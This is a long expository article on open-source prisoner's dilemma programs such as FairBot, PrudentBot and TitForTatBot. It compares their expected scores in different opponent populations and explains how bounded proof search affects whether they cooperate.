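Let p be the probability that the opponent is a PrudentBot. The designer reasoned that cooperating brings 5 from either opponent. Defecting brings 2 from a PrudentBot and 10 from a CooperateBot, for an average of 2p + 10(1 − p). This is more than 5 if p is below 5/8, so UncertainBot defects in that case and otherwise cooperates.

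The same threshold separates DefectBot from FairBot, with c = 1 − p and f = p. Since T − R = 5 and R − P = 3, defection is better when 5(1 − p) > 3p, which again gives p < 5/8.

A player who could submit PrudentBot wouldn't need the threshold. PrudentBot scores 10 against CooperateBot and 5 against another PrudentBot. At p = 5/8, its expected score is 6.875, while UncertainBot's is 5 whether it cooperates or defects. Being able to read the opponent's code is therefore worth 1.875 points at that value of p.

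The designer also considered a mixture of PrudentBots and DefectBots. Defecting guarantees 2, while cooperating brings 5 from a PrudentBot and 0 from a DefectBot. If p is the proportion of PrudentBots, cooperating has the higher expected score when 5p > 2, so PrudentBots have to make up more than two fifths of the population.

Both calculations assume that a PrudentBot will cooperate with UncertainBot whenever UncertainBot cooperates, but PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. A program that always cooperates fails this test and would get 0 from a PrudentBot, not 5. UncertainBot might pass, because it defects when it is certain of facing a DefectBot. But its action depends on the probabilities it receives, so the test would have to specify those probabilities for the imagined match with DefectBot. The designer tried to work out how Löb's theorem applies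 to UncertainBot and couldn't, so the payoff of 5 remains an assumption.

UncertainBot is also exploitable. Its designer described a TraitorBot that uses UncertainBot's probabilities to predict whether UncertainBot will cooperate, and defects if so, for a payoff of 10. A plain DefectBot does just as well, as long as UncertainBot's probabilities, and therefore its action, don't change with the opponent it actually meets.

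### No program is best against every population

PrudentBot's lead over the other programs depends on which opponents are in the population. No program can be best against every opponent, because some opponents, like those in the earlier example, cooperate only with one exact text. Barasz and colleagues reach the same conclusion using an opponent that defects against the exact text of some program X and cooperates with every other text. X gets at most 0 from this opponent, while any other program that defects against it gets 3.

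ServantOfX is a program that cooperates with the exact text of X and defects against everything else. In a population made up entirely of ServantOfX programs, only X can score more than 0. Since X can be any program, every program has some population in which it is the only good choice.

Even a modest share of servants can change the ranking. Suppose a share s of the population serves the exact text of DefectBot, and the rest are CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots as before. DefectBot gets T from each servant. PrudentBot can't find a proof that a servant will cooperate with it, because the servant won't, so both defect and PrudentBot gets P. DefectBot therefore beats PrudentBot when

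s(T − P) > f(R − P),

or 3s > 2f with the standard numbers. For example, if c and d are both 0.2 and f and s are both 0.3, DefectBot scores 1.5 and PrudentBot scores 1.2.

Allowing only modal agents as opponents doesn't rule out such cases, even though a modal agent can't respond to the exact wording of a program. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents act differently against at least one modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another does the reverse. Each of these opponents gives at least R to the agent it cooperates with and at most P to the other. Some opponents of this kind respond, as TitForTatBot does, to how a program treats unconditional cooperators, which is where PrudentBot has its one advantage over FairBot.

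Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, reached a similar result for games in which each player's algorithm is common knowledge. The paper shows that rational play is possible on many domains, where a domain is a set of games and opposing algorithms, but that each domain needs its own algorithm. The problem of choosing a program for known shares c, d and f is solvable because the shares fix the domain in advance.

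The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about Danielson's project of designing programs to do well against a variety of opponents. If a game has a fixed list of strategies, each can be compared with all the others. When players can submit any program, there is no such list, and the standard of success becomes vague. One could set a standard by giving every possible opponent a weight that shrinks as its code gets longer, but that is still a choice of population. It would make servants of long programs rare, since a servant has to contain the text of the program it serves or some way of recognising it. DefectBot is very short, however, so its servant could be short too. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in.

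Scoring well is different from finishing first. A player whose copies outnumber the PrudentBots in a tournament can finish above them by defecting against them. Both sides lose the 2 points they would have got from cooperating in each such match, but each PrudentBot plays more of these matches than each copy does. The player still ends up with fewer points than it would have got by cooperating. This section compares expected points, and by that standard defecting against a PrudentBot is a mistake.

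### How far the case for PrudentBot extends

Barasz and colleagues claim that PrudentBot is "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet, though they accept that it isn't optimal in general. They expect some opponents, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, to ignore predictions about others, and some, like FairBot and PrudentBot, to depend on those predictions in a meaningful way. They don't expect programs designed to reward odd behaviour to occur naturally, but they leave open whether this can be argued formally.

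No program can score more than PrudentBot against a population of CooperateBots, DefectBots, FairBots and PrudentBots. With other populations, the case for choosing PrudentBot depends on a guess about what people will submit, and even opponents that weren't written to hurt it can make another program the better choice.

JustBot, another program in the same paper, cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. It treats every opponent as FairBot does, so PrudentBot cooperates with it and gets 2. But JustBot checks how its opponent treats FairBot's text, not how it treats JustBot's. A program that cooperates with that exact FairBot text and defects against everything else therefore gets 3 from JustBot. If all the FairBots in the population share that text, this program matches PrudentBot against the three original types and beats it against JustBots. If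 JustBots make up a share j of the population, its expected score is j(T − R) higher than PrudentBot's. It would quickly lose that lead if the FairBots were written in many different ways, since it would defect against any whose text didn't match.

FairBots that search for proofs in PA+1 are a more ordinary example. PrudentBot can't prove that they defect against DefectBot, so it scores P against them, while an ordinary FairBot scores R. If these PA+1 FairBots make up a share g of the population, the ordinary FairBot outscores PrudentBot when g(R − P) > c(T − R), or g > c/2 with the standard numbers.

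In the second mix, where c = 0.2 and half the opponents are FairBots, FairBot and PrudentBot tie at 1.4 if one in five of those FairBots uses PA+1. If two in five do, FairBot still scores 1.4 but PrudentBot drops to 1.2. Running PrudentBot's DefectBot test in PA+2 restores its cooperation with these opponents and brings its score back to 1.6. A player who expects only a few CooperateBots therefore gains little from PrudentBot's extra test, and can lose more than they gain if the test is too weak for other people's FairBots.

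## Opponents that punish the exploitation of unconditional cooperators

PrudentBot's only advantage over FairBot so far is the extra unit it gets from each CooperateBot. Some opponents make that unit expensive. TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies what the opponent does there:

```
TitForTatBot(opponent):  if opponent(CooperateBot) = C, return C
                         otherwise return D
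```

The repeated-game strategy tit for tat copies the opponent's previous move. A one-shot game has no previous move, so TitForTatBot copies a move from an imaginary match instead. (If the opponent's proof search has no length limit, TitForTatBot needs the same oracle as the opponent in order to run it.)

TitForTatBot and FairBot cooperate:

1. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot.
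2. TitForTatBot copies that action and cooperates with FairBot.
3. PA can check both of these steps, so it proves that TitForTatBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

TitForTatBot and PrudentBot defect:

1. CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot defects against it.
2. TitForTatBot copies that action and defects against PrudentBot.
3. The statement "TitForTatBot cooperates with PrudentBot" is therefore false, and PA doesn't prove it. TitForTatBot fails the cooperation test, and PrudentBot defects.

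TitForTatBot passes the DefectBot test. DefectBot defects against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can prove this. PrudentBot would therefore have cooperated if TitForTatBot had. Both players get 0 instead of 2 because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which isn't in the match. Duclaux and colleagues proved in Lean that limited versions of FairBot and PrudentBot get the same results against TitForTatBot, given a large enough proof budget.

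### Two CooperateBots for every TitForTatBot

Suppose TitForTatBots make up a share t of the population, so that c, d, f and t add up to 1. PrudentBot and FairBot still score the same against DefectBots and FairBots. PrudentBot gets T − R more from each CooperateBot and R − P less from each TitForTatBot, so its lead over FairBot is

c(T − R) − t(R − P).

With the standard payoffs this is c − 2t. Exploiting CooperateBots pays only if there are more than two of them for every TitForTatBot.

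In the table below, TitForTatBots replace some of the FairBots in one of the earlier mixes (c = 0.2, d = 0.3 and f = 0.5).

| | f = 0.5, t = 0 | f = 0.4, t = 0.1 | f = 0.3, t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| FairBot | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| PrudentBot | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

FairBot gets 2 from either type, so its score doesn't change. PrudentBot's score falls by 0.2 each time a tenth of the population switches. PrudentBot still does at least as well as DefectBot against every type here, so the choice is between PrudentBot and FairBot.

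The proportion of CooperateBots needed to make exploiting them worthwhile depends on the payoffs. With Philipps's values of 3, 2, 1 and 0, exploitation raises a program's total score whenever CooperateBots outnumber TitForTatBots. With the UncertainBot example's values of 10, 5, 2 and 0, the gain from exploiting three CooperateBots offsets the loss from being punished by five TitForTatBots.

PrudentBot loses as much per match against FairBots that search in PA+1 as it does against TitForTatBot. Using a stronger proof system for PrudentBot's DefectBot test prevents the loss against these FairBots, but not the loss against TitForTatBot, which defects against any program that defects against CooperateBot.

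### The best reply to TitForTatBot

FairBot isn't the best possible choice in this population either. A program's action against CooperateBot determines what TitForTatBot does, but the program can still choose its own action against TitForTatBot. That leaves four combinations:

| Action against CooperateBot | Action against TitForTatBot | Score from these two types |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | 2c + 2t |
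| C | D | 2c + 3t |
| D | D | 3c |
| D | C | 3c − t |

FairBot cooperates with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, while PrudentBot defects against both. A program always does better than FairBot against these two opponents if it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against TitForTatBot, because TitForTatBot cooperates with any program that cooperates with CooperateBot. Exploiting CooperateBots scores higher than this only if they outnumber TitForTatBots by more than three to one (c > 3t).

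OBot, a program in the library that Duclaux and colleagues studied, cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot, earning its player 2, and defects against TitForTatBot, earning its player 3. But FairBot also fails OBot's test, so OBot misses out on mutual cooperation with it. A more careful program could tell FairBot from TitForTatBot by checking how each treats PrudentBot, since only FairBot cooperates with it.

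### A chain of punishers

When LaVictoire announced the PrudentBot paper online in 2013, a commenter replied with a family of such opponents, called PsTitTatBots (for "pseudo tit-for-tat"). Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each level N above it runs the opponent against level N − 1 and copies what the opponent does, so level 1 is TitForTatBot.

Someone could easily write such a program without meaning to punish anyone. A program that reciprocates by simulating its opponent risks the endless loop that Howard noticed. Lowering the level by one in each simulation prevents this, because the simulations eventually reach CooperateBot and stop.

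PrudentBot defects against every program in the chain. It defects against CooperateBot at level 0, so the level 1 program defects against it. Because PrudentBot is unexploitable, it also defects against level 1, which makes level 2 defect against it, and so on up the chain. The same is true of any unexploitable program that defects against CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates at level 0 and, by a similar induction, at every other level.

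Let w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of the levels, in a population that contains nothing else. A program that cooperates throughout gets R from every level. Other policies gain or lose relative to that:

- Defecting at every level brings T from level 0 and P from the rest. The gain is w₀(T − R) − (w₁ + w₂ + …)(R − P).
- Defecting only at level 0 brings T from level 0, S from level 1 and R from the rest. The gain is w₀(T − R) − w₁(R − S).

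Here are the payoffs when w₀ = 0.7, w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.2:

| Policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Expected score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate at every level | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Defect at every level | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Defect only at level 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Defect at levels 0 and 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

A program that defects only against level 0 cooperates with level 1, even though level 1 is certain to defect. It loses one unit per match with level 1, but level 2 copies that cooperative action, so the program gets 2 from level 2 instead of 0. A second commenter proposed this policy and pointed out that it loses only to level 1. It beats PrudentBot when (w₂ + w₃ + …)(R − P) is greater than w₁(P − S). Here it is greater by 0.3.

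No unexploitable program can follow this policy, because the policy involves accepting S. Unexploitability usually protects a program, but here it leads to mutual defection between PrudentBot and every level above 0. With these shares, the best unexploitable program cooperates at levels 0 and 1 and defects at level 2, scoring 2.2.

EBot, another program from Duclaux and colleagues, defects only at level 0. It defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with either CooperateBot or one other test program. In their results, EBot exploits CooperateBot, and TitForTatBot exploits EBot.

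The last policy in the table comes from a suggestion to defect at even levels and cooperate at odd ones. With the standard payoffs, we can work out the best policy one level at a time. Defecting at level N brings one extra unit from level N, whatever level N does. It also makes level N + 1 defect, which costs three units there, whatever the program does in return. So the best policy is to defect at level N exactly when

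w_N > 3w_{N+1}.

In the example, 0.7 is more than three times 0.1, so the program should defect at level 0. It should cooperate at level 1, because 0.1 is less than three times 0.2. It should defect at level 2, because the highest level of a finite chain is always safe to exploit, since there is no higher level to copy the defection.

Suppose instead that the chain goes on forever and each level is r times as common as the one below. Then cooperating throughout is best if r is above one third, and defecting throughout is best if r is below one third. When r is one third, level 0 makes up two thirds of the population, so there are two CooperateBots for every opponent of a higher level, the same ratio as before.

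The first commenter gave a more intuitive argument for cooperating at high levels. A program facing level 630 should consider that it may be in a simulation run by level 631. The rule above makes this argument precise. The program should weigh the real match with level 630 against the matches in which level 631 will copy its action, counting each of those matches three times.

The commenter also considered a game in which one player picks a level and the other picks any program, and noted that some Nash equilibria involve complete mutual cooperation. In one such equilibrium, the first player picks level 0 with probability 1/2, level 1 with probability 1/4, level 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each level is half as likely as the one below, so the second player's best reply is to cooperate throughout. The first player then gets 2 from every level and has no reason to change the probabilities.

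To play these policies, a program must recognise an opponent's level from unfamiliar code. The DefectBot test separates level 0 from the rest, because every higher level defects against DefectBot. Telling the higher levels apart takes other test programs. For example, OBot would separate levels 1 and 2. Level 1 cooperates with OBot because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but level 2 defects against OBot because OBot defects against level 1.

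### BabyBear and MamaBear

Another commenter in the online discussion of Barasz and colleagues' paper described the problem more generally. BabyBear can be any program, and MamaBear cooperates with you if and only if you cooperate with BabyBear. Whether you should cooperate with BabyBear then depends on the ratio of MamaBears to BabyBears, which the commenter called an empirical question.

Let b and m be the shares of BabyBears and MamaBears, and suppose your program copies whatever MamaBear does. If BabyBear cooperates with you, defecting against it is better when b(T − R) > m(R − P). If BabyBear defects, defecting is better when b(P − S) > m(R − P). With the standard payoffs, both conditions become b > 2m. So with enough MamaBears, it would make sense to cooperate even with a DefectBot, losing one unit each time.

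TitForTatBot is the MamaBear of CooperateBot. Any MamaBear can also be reversed to make a program that cooperates only if you *defect* against BabyBear. PrudentBot is partly like this with DefectBot as the BabyBear, since it refuses to cooperate with anything that cooperates with DefectBot. For every action there is a possible program that punishes it, so the mere possibility of a punisher isn't a reason to change anything. A player has to estimate the balance between the programs that reward an action and those that punish it.

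### TrollBot and JustBot

Barasz and colleagues define TrollBot to cooperate if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, which makes it the MamaBear of DefectBot. TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot.

FairBot and PrudentBot both get 0 against TrollBot, so the presence of TrollBots doesn't affect the choice between them. A player who wanted TrollBots to cooperate would have to submit a program that cooperates with DefectBots. That program would give up one unit for each DefectBot in the population and two for each PrudentBot, because PrudentBots would defect against it.

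TrollBot also does badly for its own player, scoring 2c in a population of CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots, where DefectBot scores 3c. It defects against its own copies because it defects against DefectBot. One participant in the online discussion considered it too self-destructive to be likely in practice. Another proposed defining a troll, roughly, as a program that can't survive in a population of its own copies, or of its own copies plus CooperateBots and DefectBots.

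TitForTatBot is a much more serious possibility than TrollBot. It scores 2 against its own copies, and in the same population of CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots it scores 2c + 2f, as much as FairBot. It also survived in most of the populations that Duclaux and colleagues simulated. Barasz and colleagues remark that one shouldn't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. That is reasonable for TrollBot, but the reasons for dismissing it don't apply to TitForTatBot.

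JustBot is like MamaBear, but tests how its opponent treats FairBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot, FairBot, PrudentBot and TitForTatBot, and defects only against programs like DefectBot, which already lose by defecting against FairBots. FairBot and PrudentBot each get 2 from JustBot, so JustBots don't affect the choice between those two either. They do make DefectBot a worse choice, since with JustBots in share j, DefectBot beats FairBot only if c > 2(f + t + j).

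JustBot's test is also useful for playing against the PsTitTatBot chain. EBot has a weakness against FairBots: its cooperation depends on FairBot defecting against DefectBot, which PA can't prove. FairBot therefore finds no proof that EBot cooperates, and it defects while EBot cooperates. Combining JustBot's test with PrudentBot's DefectBot test avoids this:

```
if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = C"
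and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = D", return C
otherwise return D
```

This program defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot. It achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, PrudentBot, copies of itself and every level of the chain above level 1. It still scores −1 against level 1 and, like JustBot, is vulnerable to programs that recognise FairBot's exact text.

### Whether a program should care about third parties

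A player's payoff depends only on the two actions in the match. How the opponent would treat someone else can matter only indirectly.

PrudentBot's third-party test gives it information that, by Theorem 4.10, a modal agent can't get from the current match alone. The test is therefore worth using whenever the population has enough CooperateBots.

TitForTatBot uses CooperateBot as a stand-in for itself, because an opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot will probably cooperate with TitForTatBot too. This keeps the program short and avoids both proof search and endless simulation, but the inference can fail in either direction. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot but would have cooperated with TitForTatBot if TitForTatBot had cooperated. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot but exploits TitForTatBot.

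A player who can submit FairBot has little reason to submit TitForTatBot instead:

| Opponent | Payoff to FairBot | Payoff to TitForTatBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 2 |
| JustBot | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 0 |
| OBot | 0 | −1 |
| JustBot with the DefectBot test | 2 | 3 |

TitForTatBot does better only in the last row, against a program that exploits CooperateBots and still cooperates with TitForTatBots.

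Any deterrent effect of the punishment benefits the owners of CooperateBots rather than the owners of TitForTatBots. If players know that t is more than half of c, they have a reason to submit FairBot instead of PrudentBot, and a CooperateBot gets 2 from a FairBot instead of −1 from a PrudentBot. A TitForTatBot also gets 2 from a FairBot, but its owner could have got 2 from either program by submitting FairBot. The owner of a TitForTatBot therefore loses two units each time it meets a PrudentBot.

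A player who only wants points has no good reason to punish programs for exploiting CooperateBots, unless writing a proof-based program is too difficult. A player who cares what happens to the CooperateBots might have a reason, but then the payoffs in the table don't describe everything that player wants. LaVictoire similarly points out that if you care about your opponents' interests enough to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting them, the game isn't a true prisoner's dilemma.

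It is still unsafe to ignore punishers. If a TitForTatBot is in the population, PrudentBot loses two units to it, whether or not the TitForTatBot's author had a good reason to submit it.

### How common punishers are

The first reply to the PsTitTatBot example conceded that PrudentBot does badly against the chain but still defended defecting at every level. It argued that CooperateBots occur naturally, so defecting is fine unless one expects the higher levels to be more common than CooperateBots. That threshold is too high, because with the standard payoffs PrudentBot falls behind FairBot once the higher levels are more than half as common as CooperateBots.

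LaVictoire's post explains "naturally" by treating any natural phenomenon that doesn't predict your actions as in effect a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. It argues that a good program shouldn't make concessions to a rock just because the rock happened not to fall on it. If the population includes rocks, CooperateBots probably outnumber punishers by far more than two to one, since a punisher has to be able to work out how you treat rocks. But in a programming contest, people write all the opponents, so the number of CooperateBots depends on how many people choose to submit one.

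There are also reasons to expect some punishers among human-written programs. The chain is a simple way to write a reciprocating program without proof search. Another commenter noted that many people consider certain strategies unfair for cultural or biological reasons, and that a group of unfamiliar intelligences might punish strategies for no reason an outsider could see. The commenter added that how often this happens is a scientific question, not a philosophical one.

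*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports on a small sample, a 2013 contest between 21 programs that could read each other's code. Three of them were CooperateBots. With the standard payoffs, exploiting all three would gain three units, and two TitForTatBots would be enough to cancel that gain.

Some of the people involved had considered how programs treat third parties. One described an unsubmitted design that would run each opponent against several DefectBots and defect if the opponent cooperated, but never decided whether to exploit CooperateBots or cooperate with them in case other programs rewarded this. One submitted entry ran its opponents against a disguised DefectBot, a test that PrudentBot would pass. Another cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against everyone else, which is the best reply to a population of CooperateBots and TitForTatBots when c < 3t. People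 do write third-party tests, but 21 entries are too few to estimate how common TitForTatBots would be in another contest.

A player with access to a sample of likely opponents could choose between FairBot and PrudentBot by running both against each opponent, without classifying anyone's code. PrudentBot's lead over FairBot grows by one unit for each opponent that cooperates with both programs while PrudentBot defects, and shrinks by two for each that reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot but mutual defection with PrudentBot. Some opponents in the second group may be FairBots with stronger proof systems, so the player should retest that group with a PrudentBot that uses PA+2 or higher. Any that still defect are either punishers or FairBots that require a PrudentBot with an even stronger proof system.

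The sample has to come from the population the player will face. A count of rocks is little help in predicting which programs will enter a contest, and results from one contest may be misleading for the next if the entrants have read them and changed their programs.

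## What changes when the search for proofs is limited

Testing FairBot and PrudentBot against a sample of opponents only works if both programs finish running, and as defined so far they might not. FairBot has to defect when no proof of cooperation exists, but a program that tries one proof after another never runs out of proofs to try. Oesterheld points out that no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, so the unlimited FairBot isn't a computer program in the usual sense.

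A working version therefore needs a proof budget, the greatest length of proof it will look for:

```
LimitedFairBot(k)(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(LimitedFairBot(k)) = C" in at most k characters, return C
    otherwise return D
```

Critch measures the length of a proof in characters instead of lines, because a three-line proof is no use if its first line is too long for any computer to store.

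The budget makes the search finite, but it can still be very slow. The simplest method, which Critch and colleagues use in their definitions, checks every string in alphabetical order to see whether it is a proof. Even a two-symbol alphabet gives more than 10³⁰ strings of 100 characters, so Duclaux and colleagues prove what their programs do instead of running them. However, Critch and colleagues note that two limited FairBots would finish in a fraction of a second if they happened to try the right proof first, and they conjecture that a well-guided search could succeed on an ordinary computer.

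Some of the earlier results hold for any budget k. A limited FairBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. It also defects against DefectBot, since it can't prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. Cooperation needs a large enough k. Ten characters aren't enough for a proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so LimitedFairBot(10) defects against it.

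### Why limited FairBots still cooperate

Two unlimited FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which puts no limit on the length of the proof. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length. In what follows, □ₖX means "PA proves X in at most k characters", and X(k) is a statement about the number k.

> If PA proves that □ₖX(k) → X(k) for every k, then PA proves X(k) for every k above some threshold.

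Let X(k) be the statement that LimitedFairBot(k) cooperates with its own copy. The program's code guarantees that □ₖX(k) → X(k), so PA proves X(k) for every large enough k.

The two programs can still find a proof within their budget k, because the theorem supplies a single proof of fixed length that covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing that number in, and making the budget ten times larger adds only a few characters to the proof. The budget therefore soon exceeds the length of the proof.

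The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. For each k, let Y(k) be the sentence "if Y(k) has a short proof, then X(k)", where "short" means well below k characters but well above the number of digits in k.

1. Suppose Y(k) has a short proof. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves that Y(k) has a short proof. Combining this with Y(k) gives a proof of X(k), and the total length is still below k.
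2. So □ₖX(k) holds, and by assumption X(k) follows.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if Y(k) has a short proof, then X(k). This is what Y(k) states, so they prove Y(k).
4. Steps 1 to 3 form one proof that covers every large k, so the version for any particular k is short. Y(k) therefore has a short proof, and X(k) follows.

Step 1 depends on how many characters PA needs to confirm a proof of a given length. Critch and colleagues assumed that this number grows in proportion to the length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker, degree-16 polynomial bound for their own system and showed that it is enough because step 1 only has to confirm short proofs. The proof of this bound took up 96,000 of the 159,000 lines in their Lean code.

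Critch shows that two differently written FairBots cooperate even if their proof-search budgets, m and n, differ, as long as both budgets are above a threshold. Each program also gets an extra allowance that grows with the length of its opponent's code, because a proof about the opponent has to refer to that code.

A bigger budget can lower FairBot's score. With a tiny budget, FairBot defects against everyone and scores 3c. With enough to prove that CooperateBots cooperate, but not that other FairBots do, it scores only 2c. With enough to prove both, it scores 2c + 2f. If c = 0.5, d = 0.3 and f = 0.2, these scores are 1.5, 1.0 and 1.4.

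### Why PrudentBot is harder to limit

FairBot cooperates with another FairBot after proving that a search succeeds. When PrudentBot faces FairBot, its DefectBot test also requires a proof that a search fails, namely FairBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. When FairBot's proof search is unlimited, PA can't prove this, so the original PrudentBot uses PA+1 for the DefectBot test. When FairBot searches only proofs of up to k characters, PA can prove it by checking every string of up to k characters, but the length of that proof is exponential in k. If PrudentBot uses PA for both tests, with the same limit k as FairBot, it needs a much shorter proof.

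Duclaux and colleagues give an example in which a search fails but no proof of its failure fits within the length limit. AntiBot looks for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate and PA would have proved something false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects, which means the statement that AntiBot defects against its own copy is true but has no proof within k characters.

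It is not known whether PA can prove, within the length limit, that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. FairBot could find a proof that DefectBot cooperates only if PA were inconsistent, so PA can rule this out by proving Con(k), the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction in k characters or fewer. Duclaux and colleagues show that the converse also holds approximately. If the proof PrudentBot needs fits within the limit, then PA can prove Con(k) in about k characters. Whether PA can prove Con(k) that briefly is an open problem.

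The known bounds don't settle whether the shortest proof of Con(k) fits within k characters. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák 2016) reports Harvey Friedman's 1979 result that any proof of Con(k) has at least k^ε characters, for some fixed ε above zero. It also gives an upper bound for PA that is polynomial in k. If, for example, the lower bound were √k and the upper bound k², then for a budget of one million characters the shortest proof could have anywhere from a thousand characters to a trillion. For some theories with finitely many axioms, and a convenient proof rule, the shortest proof is between roughly k/(log k)² and a constant times k, which still doesn't answer the question.

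Proofs of cooperation are short because one general proof covers every large k. PA can't have a general proof of Con(k) for every k, because PA would then prove its own consistency. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives Gödel's theorem from Friedman's bound. A general proof would give each Con(k) a proof whose length grows only like the logarithm of k, which is eventually less than the k^ε that the bound requires.

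### How the limited PrudentBot plays

Critch and colleagues listed a limited PrudentBot among their open problems, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one. Their version uses the same proof system and the same budget for both tests. They proved what it does in each of the two possible cases, for all large budgets. Each cell below gives PrudentBot's action, the opponent's action and PrudentBot's payoff.

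| Opponent | No short enough proof of failure | Short enough proof of failure |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C: 3 | D, C: 3 |
| DefectBot | D, D: 0 | D, D: 0 |
| Limited FairBot | D, D: 0 | C, C: 2 |
| Limited PrudentBot | D, D: 0 | C, C: 2 |
| TitForTatBot | D, D: 0 | D, D: 0 |
| EBot | D, C: 3 | C, C: 2 |

PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot whether or not the search for proofs is limited, because CooperateBot never defects against DefectBot. With a limited search, PrudentBot can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot only if a proof that FairBot's own search fails fits within the limit. If none does, PrudentBot defects against FairBot, and FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. Two PrudentBots then also defect against each other, because neither can prove that the other defects against DefectBot.

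In this unfavourable case, PrudentBot defects against all fourteen programs that Duclaux and colleagues matched it with. It still isn't equivalent to DefectBot. EBot, for instance, defects against DefectBot but cooperates with PrudentBot. PrudentBot can't prove within its search limit that EBot will cooperate, so it defects and gets 3.

Replacing the DefectBot test with a simulation doesn't help. PrudentBot could run FairBot against DefectBot and observe the defection, but FairBot would then have to prove the result of that simulation before it could cooperate. The same problem arises with DBot, another program in the same library, which runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent does there. In the unfavourable case, DBot cooperates with the limited FairBot, but FairBot defects because it can't prove that DBot will cooperate.

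Using a different third party wouldn't avoid the difficulty either, because FairBot acts differently from CooperateBot only when it defects, and it defects only when its search for a proof fails.

### The scores in the unfavourable case

When no proof of failure fits the budget, the limited PrudentBot gets P instead of R from each FairBot. Its lead over FairBot becomes

c(T − R) − f(R − P),

or c − 2f with the standard payoffs. This is the same as DefectBot's lead over FairBot, because PrudentBot now scores the same as DefectBot against CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots.

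| | c = 0.5, d = 0.3, f = 0.2 | c = 0.2, d = 0.3, f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited FairBot | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Limited PrudentBot, unfavourable case | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Limited PrudentBot, favourable case | 1.9 | 1.6 |

In the first mix, PrudentBot does better than FairBot in either case, but its lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 in the unfavourable case. In the second mix, the better choice depends on the open problem. A player who assigns probability q to the favourable case expects a payoff of 0.6 + q from PrudentBot, so PrudentBot is the better choice only if q is above 0.8. If the population also has a share t of TitForTatBots, PrudentBot's lead in the unfavourable case falls to c − 2(f + t).

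### Whether a larger budget solves the problem

A player can avoid this gamble by giving the DefectBot test a larger budget, K, than the cooperation test. If K is exponentially larger than k, PrudentBot is certain to find a proof that a FairBot with budget k defects against DefectBot, because a proof in PA can check every string of up to k characters.

FairBot must still prove, within k characters, that PrudentBot's longer search succeeds. It can do this without reproducing the long proof, using an argument that covers every k:

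- If FairBot's search against DefectBot fails, checking every string gives a proof that it fails.
- If the search succeeds, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the search fails.

Either way, the proof that PrudentBot needs exists and fits within K. Once the DefectBot test is settled, PrudentBot's rule reduces to FairBot's, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation for large k. The same reasoning works for two copies of PrudentBot. Pudlák's upper bound suggests that K could be polynomially rather than exponentially larger than k.

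But for any fixed K, a FairBot with a large enough budget will fail the test, because Friedman's bound implies that the proof must get longer as the opponent's budget grows.

A better solution is to keep PA+1 for the DefectBot test, as the original PrudentBot does. Pudlák notes that if one theory proves another's consistency, it can prove each bounded consistency statement with a proof whose length grows only logarithmically with the bound. PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom, so one general proof shows that every limited FairBot searching in PA defects against DefectBot. Applying this proof to a particular FairBot means writing in its budget, which adds only a few characters. PA can confirm that this short proof exists, so FairBot can too, and PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate without a larger budget for the DefectBot test.

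Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets there is "no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". This is true when every program uses the same proof system, as in their set-up, but a player who can choose the proof system for each test can still move to a stronger one. For PrudentBot, the argument above supports Barasz and colleagues' claim that their results extend to limited programs. Their original two-system design therefore recovers the score of 3c + 2f once its budget is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues did not check this version in Lean.

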